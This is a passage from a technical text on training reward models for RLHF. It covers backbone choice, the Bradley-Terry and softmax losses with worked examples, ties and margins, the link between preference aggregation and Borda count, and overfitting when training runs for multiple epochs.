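*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a model with 2 billion parameters. With 40,000 comparisons, the frozen version predicted 63.9 per cent of held-out comparisons and the fully trained version 68.8 per cent. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 63.8 and 72.1 per cent. The frozen version gained nothing from ten times as much data, even though its head was a small nonlinear network rather than a linear layer. On two test sets from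 other sources, it trailed the fully trained version by 7.0 and 1.7 points when both were trained on the larger dataset.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), trained heads on frozen Qwen models and used them to choose answers to test questions. On reading comprehension, the head on a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer to which the same model gave the highest probability was correct 67 per cent of the time. So the model had information about the right answers that the head couldn't recover from the final hidden state. On shorter language tasks the head did better than the probabilities, choosing correctly 62 per cent of the time compared with 54 per cent.

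A bigger head adds little once the backbone is trainable. The same researchers replaced a linear head of 1,536 weights with one of 19 million, and average scores on three sets of tasks changed by less than two points in either direction. A bigger head may not be enough when the backbone is frozen, either. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million weights on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model correctly predicted only 60 to 61 per cent of the comparisons it had trained on. The backbone was also heavily compressed, which may have lowered its accuracy.

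Freezing seems to work better for models that process both images and text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head on frozen features, although it warns that higher accuracy on comparisons doesn't always mean better choices among a policy's own outputs. As a compromise, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the new head in full, together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the backbone.

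During full training, the random head can distort useful features of the backbone, which makes the reward model worse on unfamiliar text. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the old output layer alongside the new head and continuing to train it on the preferred responses. With 400,000 comparisons, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on familiar data and by 6.4 and 2.2 points on the two outside test sets. Removing the output layer is standard, but these results suggest it may not be the best choice.

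Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use a single network, with several heads, as both reward model and policy. They hoped that the reward model would improve along with the policy and be harder to exploit, but they couldn't make it work. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model but two million training responses for the policy, so keeping the network good at both tasks required many passes over the labels, which made it overfit. Since then, the reward model and the policy have usually been separate networks.

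### The backbones OpenAI used

Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Each time they retrained it during online data collection, they started again from the original language model with a new, randomly initialised head. Stiennon and colleagues started from their fine-tuned summarisers, which had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and kept the reward model the same size as the policy.

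The InstructGPT paper gives two accounts of how its reward model was initialized. According to the main text, Ouyang and colleagues started from the SFT model with its output layer removed. According to the appendix, they started the final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mainly question answering and reasoning, a choice they made "mostly for historical reasons". They report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model, so the discrepancy probably made little difference.

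They used this one reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, for reasons the appendix doesn't give. The instability was a particular problem because PPO also needs a value function, a network that predicts the reward, and theirs started as a copy of the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter model trained stably over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step) and, in preliminary experiments, produced policies as good as the larger one did. Using it for every policy also made the effect of policy size easier to see.

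The larger reward model would also have required more memory and compute. PPO uses four networks: the policy, a fixed copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. For the largest policy, these would have totaled 700 billion parameters if each had 175 billion, compared with 362 billion when the reward model and value function had 6 billion each. A reward model can evidently help train a policy 29 times its size, at least for the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent in 2021 and 2022.

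### The open reproduction

Huang and colleagues describe in much more detail how size affects accuracy. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries, added a head, and trained it for one pass over 92,858 comparisons from OpenAI's released data, in batches of 64. They turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage, but Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 for every stage and size, and reward-model training was stable.

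They trained each size four times, and the table gives average agreement in per cent:

| Agreement with | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers, on Reddit summaries | 62.8 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| Labelers, on news summaries | 62.7 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model acting as judge | about 40 | 72.6 | 76.7 |

The reward models did as well on news as on Reddit posts, although they had not trained on any news. The Reddit test was demanding, since it included 241 pairings of summary sources and the training data only 47. The smallest model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it had learned a different set of preferences. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model scored 51 per cent on one batch and 77 per cent on another, so a single average is a poor guide to how a reward model will do on a particular kind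 of comparison.

Labelers rated their confidence on a scale from 1, for confidence in one summary, to 9, for confidence in the other, so both ends mark clear preferences. This explains a result that puzzled Huang and colleagues, who treated 1 as very low confidence. Their largest model was right 79.5 per cent of the time when labelers gave a 1 and 76.5 per cent of the time when they gave a 9. Its accuracy was lowest near the middle of the scale, at 58 to 59 per cent, where the labelers were unsure.

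Huang and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a score for each response. At all three sizes, these scores predicted the labelers' choices less well than a scalar head did. One likely reason is that a head can change a score substantially by adjusting a few weights, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

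Size had the clearest effect of everything they varied for the reward model. They explain most of the other details, such as the separate padding token and the starting weights, but don't compare results with and without them. Their list is therefore good evidence of what a working recipe contains, but weaker evidence of how much each part contributes.

Larger models also did better on other data. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), fully trained reward models with 70 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters reached 60.8, 64.4 and 66.5 per cent accuracy on SHP. One estimate put label errors in SHP at 48 per cent. If those errors were random, no model could predict held-out labels more than about 52 per cent of the time. All three models exceeded that, so the labels must follow some consistent pattern.

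### Choosing a backbone now

Researchers can choose among dozens of open models, but in December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, used Meta's Llama 3 family. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this default was justified by training reward models from 40 backbones on the same data. Within each size group, the best backbone beat the Llama model by 3 to 14 per cent. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better.

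Despite those results, Qwen is not always the best backbone. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, mostly of picking the one correct response out of four. Of two 8-billion-parameter reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.4. The best backbone also depended on the subject. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, consistent with Qwen's own strength in mathematics. Size helped modestly overall. With similar training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone scored 76.1 and an 8-billion-parameter one 72.8. Both scored well below the Llama-based Skywork model, which was trained on carefully cleaned data.

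Existing benchmarks can narrow the choice of backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues found that many ordinary language-model benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or above with reward-model accuracy, but were poor at identifying the few best backbones. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better.

How much training the backbone has already had also matters. Ahrabian and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for which successive training stages are public:

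| Backbone | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| After DPO as well | 81.6 |
| After a further stage of reinforcement learning | 80.2 |

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came on difficult chat questions and safety. The later decline may be particular to this series, since Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 83.2. Ouyang and colleagues found that the starting point hardly mattered, but they had hundreds of thousands of comparisons, while Ahrabian and colleagues deliberately used a small dataset. A reward model trained on few comparisons probably depends more on what its backbone has already learned. Starting from an SFT model is the safer choice in either case, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* still does so in 2026.

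The right backbone also depends on how researchers will use the scores. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses, so it is reasonable to choose the highest-scoring model for best-of-N. For PPO, they trained one policy against 17 reward models. Nearly all the reward models built on the policy's own lineage produced similarly good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those built on a related model outside that lineage often failed to improve the policy, despite high benchmark scores. They therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a good reward model to a backbone from the policy's own lineage. Ziegler and Stiennon had already used the same lineage for the reward model and the policy.

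## Training the score on comparisons

A new scalar head returns a number for any prompt and response, but the number is meaningless until the model is trained. The training data contains no target scores, only the labelers' choices. The Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into a loss that can train the whole network.

### From choices to a loss

Written as an equation, the Bradley-Terry assumption is

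ln [P / (1 − P)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

where P is the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B, x is the prompt and r is the score. Solving for P gives

P = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent.

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

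loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used this loss.

The formula is a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of inputs through σ. Both responses go through the same head, so the bias cancels and the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the differences between their hidden states. Training a linear head on a frozen backbone is therefore ordinary logistic regression without a constant term. If the backbone is trained too, the network also learns the inputs to that regression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model, which economists use to infer preferences from choices.

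A reward model learns from comparisons and never gets a target score. Programmers often call its scalar head a "regression head", because a layer with one output could also predict a house price, but the name is loose. Regression of that kind needs a target number for each input and penalizes the distance from it, which is how PPO's value function learns, as Lambert notes. The reward model's loss keeps falling after the model ranks a pair correctly, and it is lowest when the gap between the two scores matches the odds of the labelers' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, understates this when it says the loss only requires the model to rank pairs correctly.

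### The gradient in numbers

In the beach example, the labeler picked summary B, which the reward model had given a probability of 0.69, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If p is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the preferred score and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected one. Training therefore raises B's score and lowers A's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 on each. If the labeler had picked A, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have raised A's score and lowered B's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.69 on each.

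| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and confidently have almost no effect on training. Confident mistakes have the most effect, and so do wrong labels on clear pairs, because the loss is calculated from the label whether or not it is right.

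Suppose that 73 per cent of labelers would choose B. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.73, which means a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. At that point the forces balance: 73 per cent of the labels widen the gap with a weight of 0.27, and 27 per cent narrow it with a weight of 0.73. The average loss there is about 0.58, and no scores can bring it lower. A model that scores every response equally has a loss of 0.69, so on comparisons this noisy, all the possible learning happens between 0.69 and 0.58. (The 73 per cent is the share who choose B. Two labelers picked at random from this group would agree only 61 per cent of the time.)

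If every labeler chose B, widening the gap between the scores would always lower the loss, so training would keep pushing them apart. Most datasets have only one label per comparison, so every comparison in them looks unanimous. The gaps stay moderate only because similar comparisons with opposite labels share the same parameters, and because training stops early.

### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses, so they needed a loss for four options. They used the softmax, which gives each option a probability in proportion to e^(score):

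loss = −log [e^r(x, chosen) / (e^r(x, 1) + e^r(x, 2) + e^r(x, 3) + e^r(x, 4))].

The paper omits the formula's minus sign, so minimising the printed version would train the model to give the chosen response the lowest score.

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x, chosen) gives 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is σ(gap). The four-way loss therefore extends the pairwise loss to more options. If the four scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5 and the labeler picks the first option, that option's probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.66, compared with 1.39 if all four scores were equal. Training pushes the chosen score up with a weight of 0.48 and the others down with weights of 0.23, 0.16 and 0.09, so the highest of the other scores is pushed down most. The loss can also be extended to a complete ranking.

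### Ties, confidence and margins

The pairwise loss uses only which response the labeler preferred. Labelers often also know that two responses are equally good or that one is far better, and researchers have to decide whether to use that information.

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties between responses of similar quality but dropped those pairs from training. This discards evidence that the two scores should be close. A simple way to keep that evidence is to count a tie as half a choice for each response, which makes the loss for that pair lowest when the gap is zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead adds a threshold, m, to the Bradley-Terry model. The labeler picks B with probability σ(gap − m), picks A with probability σ(−gap − m), and otherwise calls a tie. With a gap of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the probabilities are 57 per cent for B,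 21 per cent for A and 21 per cent for a tie.

That paper reports benefits from modelling ties but leaves datasets with human-labeled ties to future work. *TODO* (2024) finds that a tie-aware model beat standard direct preference optimisation across a range of tests, but also leaves reward models to future work. There is therefore little evidence that ties improve a scalar reward model trained on human labels, though the argument for keeping them makes sense.

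People use confidence scales differently, as they do rating scales. Stiennon and colleagues had to find a separate cutoff for each labeler, above which that person's choices agreed with the researchers' 80 per cent of the time on average. They applied these cutoffs only to the validation data, not to the training loss. An answer on a nine-point scale could serve as a target probability, such as 0.9 for a confident choice and 0.6 for a hesitant one, but only after a similar calibration for each labeler.

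A margin puts the strength of the preference directly into the loss. Lambert describes the version in Meta's Llama 2, where the loss becomes −log σ(gap − m) and m is larger for a stronger preference. This has the same form as the probability of a win in the model with ties, but m now comes from the labels. If the preferred response has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, m could be 3. A gap of 0.8 then has a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, and training pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.31. The drawback is that the gap no longer equals the log odds of a labeler's choice.

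According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale, and no variant of the loss has become standard. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a way to learn margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, so annotators don't have to rate the strength of a preference with a number. The plain loss is still a sensible default for most projects, since Meta is the largest developer known to have tried margins and it abandoned them.

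### What the score means

Since only the gaps matter, all the scores for a prompt can shift by a constant without affecting the fit, and the constant can differ between prompts. A model could score two summaries of the beach post at 0.4 and 1.2 and two summaries of a post about fleas at 5.4 and 6.2. It would fit the comparisons exactly as well as a model that scored both pairs at 0.4 and 1.2. The comparisons give no evidence that the worse flea summary is better than the better beach summary.

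The same network parameters produce every score, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants, but this can't be checked with comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) raises the possibility of comparing responses to different prompts, which would test it. The paper also notes that the Bradley-Terry model is traditionally applied to a limited set of players who meet repeatedly. In a reward dataset, almost every response is a new player with very few matches. The model is still workable here because what the shared network learns from one response carries over to others. The paper proves that such a network can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant.

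All three OpenAI papers set the zero point after training by subtracting a single constant from all the scores, which doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. For Stiennon and colleagues, the posters' own summaries then score zero on average over the whole dataset, but a summary that scores zero isn't necessarily as good as the poster's own summary of the same post.

In theory, the remaining differences between prompts don't affect the trained policy. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is larger for a weaker penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all of these results by the same number,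 which the rescaling removes. The constants do matter if someone applies a fixed cutoff, such as rejecting every response that scores below zero, or gives unfinished responses a fixed score of −1.

Comparisons do determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would turn the gap of 0.8 into 1.6 and the prediction of 69 per cent into 83 per cent, and the loss would be lower for whichever fits the comparisons better. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless rescaled their scores each time they retrained the reward model, to keep the scale the same and the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. After rescaling, a gap between two scores generally no longer equals the log odds.

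*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that relative scores give no trustworthy threshold for an acceptable response. It instead trains a model to predict a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that response A beats response B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's, so the model can still train on comparisons. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, but the two had different backbones and the Bradley-Terry model was ahead on two of the benchmarks. Adding the quality labels lowered the average only slightly, to 73.9, so tying the scale to absolute quality seems to reduce ranking accuracy very little.

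### Cycles and divided opinion

The Bradley-Terry model makes a testable prediction about triples of responses. If 73 per cent of labelers prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 1.99, so 88 per cent should prefer A to C.

Groups of people can break this rule even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, even though two thirds of labelers agree on each pair.

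Cycles are an extreme case. More often, labelers want different things, and the reward model has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeler's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory defined here as the average probability that a response beats another. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

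Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For each response, this derivative is proportional to the difference between its predicted and actual average win rates, so the two rates must be equal. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score. The underlying identity goes back to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but they assumed that their model was correct. The result from Halpern and colleagues is stronger because it also holds when the model is wrong.

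An example shows how this can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority of labelers prefers A to each of the other options, but B gets the highest score because labelers always prefer it to C. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of labelers prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. Reward models can thus fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness they inherit from the Borda count.

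Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 per cent of labelers rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and the usual criticism is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Favouring broad acceptability may often be a reasonable compromise for a general assistant.

Borda also gives labelers a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 per cent group claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first. This incentive probably matters little for contractors paid by the hour, but more for a company that trains on its users' feedback.

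### What comparisons leave out

Some disagreement among labelers is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank responses by their average value if labelers' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but differences in what people need usually don't.

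Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users are in this group, training scores a response with the grant information 1.39 points below one without it. If each richer student loses 1 unit of value from the information and each poorer student gains 10, including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user. If each poorer student gains only 1 unit, including it produces an average loss of 0.6. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no training method can use them to distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this limit holds in general, so a better loss function can't remove it.

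They also measured the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where labelers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a cautious version uses the score at the 1st percentile.

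| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score fails half as often as the single score, but its accuracy is two points lower. The distributions were also wider, relative to the differences between responses, when the model trained on both parts, so they can reveal context that nobody recorded. When developers know which criterion each labeler used, they can solve the problem more directly by training two reward models and combining them explicitly.

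### How far the voting analogy holds

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless related responses, and the model itself changes as training data arrives.

The choice of pairs is especially important. Halpern and colleagues state a version of the theorem in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears, so a response's score depends on which responses it is compared with. In the example above, suppose the sampling produced four nearly identical versions of A, and labelers split evenly when comparing them with each other. Each version would then have an average win rate of 54 per cent, and B would have 52 per cent, so A would overtake B although nobody's opinion had changed. Language models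 often produce such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to responses in large groups of similar ones, but someone still has to define which responses count as similar.

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested uneven sampling on a language model that predicts the outcomes of a simulated robot push. A truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened. When most candidates came from the model's own predictions, the ideal Bradley-Terry solution did not match the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. Training also moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. Such an outcome can still win a comparison if the other candidate is even further from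 what happened. The experiment used the language model's own probabilities instead of a scalar head, but it is still a good reason not to read Bradley-Terry scores as frequencies.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear head on fixed features can score one response below another that every labeler likes less. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the model may misorder a pair on which all labelers agree in order to fit a larger number of others. The proof constructs a case where this happens but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

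A more radical alternative gives up assigning each response its own score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a maximal lottery, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Nash learning from human feedback pursues the same goal by training a policy against versions of itself, using a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. In the three-way cycle, the ideal policy would give each response a third of the time. In the 60–40 example, it would always give A. Halpern and colleagues report that this approach has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction when each labeler contributes one comparison, and that a Bradley-Terry reward has a weaker guarantee. Switching to direct preference optimisation doesn't solve the aggregation problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes.

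Changing the data may be easier than changing the loss. If labelers split evenly between two responses, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or the group contains two opposed camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions. The OpenAI labelers each made many comparisons, so recording who made each choice would already provide some of this information.

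## Overfitting to the comparison data

A reward model overfits when it keeps getting better at predicting the comparisons it trains on but gets worse at predicting new ones. This happens unusually early. Many neural networks train for dozens of epochs, or passes through their training data, but the reward models in all three OpenAI papers trained for only one.

### One pass through the data

Ziegler and colleagues trained for a single epoch because they had little human data. As new labels arrived, each retraining started afresh and went once through all the labels collected so far, so no version of the model trained on the same label twice. Stiennon and colleagues also trained for one epoch, in batches of 64 comparisons.

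Ouyang and colleagues found that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss", the loss on held-out comparisons. The learning rate mattered much less. They started at 0.000009 and gradually lowered it to a tenth of that, and changes of up to 50 per cent in the rate gave similar results.

The same researchers trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, although the validation loss of those models also started to rise after one. They continued because more epochs improved both the reward model's scores for the text and people's ratings of it. An SFT model can write better text while giving a lower probability to the one answer a labeler wrote. A reward model's validation loss measures how well it predicts people's choices, which is much closer to what the model is for. A rising loss is therefore a more worrying sign in a reward model,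 though the loss can rise without any change in how the model ranks responses.

### What overfitting looks like

When a reward model overfits, its training loss keeps falling towards zero while its validation loss reaches a minimum and then climbs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons may fall later, or hardly at all, because it depends only on which response scores higher, whereas the loss also depends on how far apart the two scores are.

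Suppose that a model scores the more popular response higher in every held-out pair, and that 73 per cent of labelers prefer that response. The table shows what happens if further training widens all the gaps without changing the order of any pair:

| Gap between the two scores | Predicted share who prefer the higher-scored response | Accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.58 |
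| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 1.10 |

A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. The model in the last two rows has a higher loss than that, even though it ranks responses as well as before. Dividing all its scores by a constant would bring the loss back down. Rescaling cannot fix a model that has started to put pairs in the wrong order, so falling accuracy is the more serious symptom. Overconfident gaps between scores still do harm if nobody corrects them, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty when a policy trains against the scores.

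In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), reward models trained in the standard way began to overfit after one or two epochs. Their accuracy dropped clearly on HH-RLHF but not on the Reddit summaries, so accuracy alone doesn't always reveal overfitting. Even on the summaries, policies trained against these models' scores were noticeably worse than policies trained against reward models that used a method to reduce overfitting.

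### Rankings that repeat every response

Ouyang and colleagues also ran into overfitting. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. At first the researchers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate judgment. The reward model overfit after a single pass over this dataset.

Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. In one epoch, the network therefore trains on each response in up to eight separate updates, and on the prompt 36 times. For the responses, this is much like training for eight epochs. The model can lower its loss by memorising which texts tend to win, without learning what makes them good.

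A single ranking mistake can also mislabel several pairs. If a labeler ranks first a response that should have been fifth, four of the 36 pairs have the wrong label, and all four errors favour the same response. Shuffling the pairs spreads these errors over the epoch, so four separate updates train the network towards the same mistake.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from a ranking together and treat them as a single training example. For a prompt with nine responses, training works as follows:

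1. The network scores each of the nine responses once.
2. The code subtracts the scores from one another to get the gaps for all 36 pairs.
3. It calculates the usual loss for each pair and averages the 36 results.
4. It averages over all the prompts in the batch and updates the network once.

As a formula, the loss for one prompt is

loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

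where K is the number of responses and the sum runs over all K(K−1)/2 pairs in the ranking. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6. Pairs from one ranking overlap so heavily that equal weight for each prompt is a sensible choice.

Each update now takes the whole ranking into account. Suppose all nine scores start out equal. Each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down with the same weight of 0.5. The top response wins eight pairs, so its score gets a total upward push of 8 × 0.5 / 36, or about 0.11. The fifth response wins four pairs and loses four, so the pushes cancel and its score does not change. With shuffled pairs, separate updates would have pushed it up four times and down four times, and the network could have memorised more of the text with each update.

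The method also saves computing. Scoring each of the nine responses once takes nine runs of the network, while scoring both responses in each of the 36 pairs separately takes 72. A batch held 64 prompts, so it contained up to 576 responses and 2,304 comparisons. The epoch of 33,207 prompts took about 519 updates.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the model no longer overfitted and that its validation accuracy and loss were much better, but they give no figures. Part of the improvement may have come from making fewer updates. If the shuffled batches had held 64 comparisons each, one epoch would have taken between about 3,100 and 18,700 updates, depending on the length of the rankings. To separate the two effects, a test would have to hold the number of updates fixed.

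Ziegler and colleagues did not have this problem, because their softmax loss used all four scores together and each response took part in one update per epoch. The risk arises whenever someone converts rankings into pairs. Ordinary training code makes no distinction between 100,000 pairs from 100,000 prompts and 100,000 pairs from 3,000 prompts, but a model will overfit to the second dataset much sooner.

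### Why one rare comparison can do so much damage

When a pair has only one label, widening the gap between its two scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart. Zhu and colleagues argue that this causes overfitting when some responses get far fewer comparisons than others.

The example uses one adjustable score for each of three options instead of a neural network. Option 1 has a true value of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true value of 0. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so option 1 should win 73 per cent of its comparisons with either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one comparison of options 1 and 3.

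The thousand comparisons determine the first gap well. If option 1 wins 731 of them, the best-fitting gap is 1.0, which is correct. In the single comparison, option 1 wins with a probability of 73 per cent and option 3 with a probability of 27 per cent. Complete training pushes option 3's score towards minus infinity if it loses and plus infinity if it wins. Both estimates are badly wrong, since the true gap is 1, but the second is worse in practice because a policy that maximises the score will then always choose option 3.

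Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which complete training has at least a 9 per cent chance of producing an arbitrarily large loss on new data. In their construction, one pair of options is rare, and each comparison has a 1 in n chance of involving it, where n is the size of the dataset. The rare pair appears exactly once at least 36 per cent of the time, and when it does, the weaker option wins about 27 per cent of the time. As the number of options grows, the chance that at least one of them gets a runaway score approaches certainty. The problem goes away if every pair gets enough comparisons, because the fitted scores then converge to the true ones.

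In a real dataset nearly every pair appears only once, but the network's shared parameters keep most scores from becoming extreme at first. A feature that many responses share, such as leaving out the main point of a post, appears in thousands of comparisons that partly disagree, which keeps its effect on the score moderate. A feature that occurs in only a handful of responses, such as an unusual phrase, is in the same position as option 3. The network tends to learn common features first and the quirks of single examples later, which would explain why the first epoch helps and later ones do harm. Zhu and colleagues prove their results only for options with separate scores, so this extension to language models is plausible but not established.

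They do show why stopping early works in the simple case. If all the scores start out equal and training takes one step on all the data, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 3 won its only comparison, which was against option 1. Option 1 then has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net of 461. Option 2 has a net of −462 and option 3 a net of 1, so option 1 gets the highest score.

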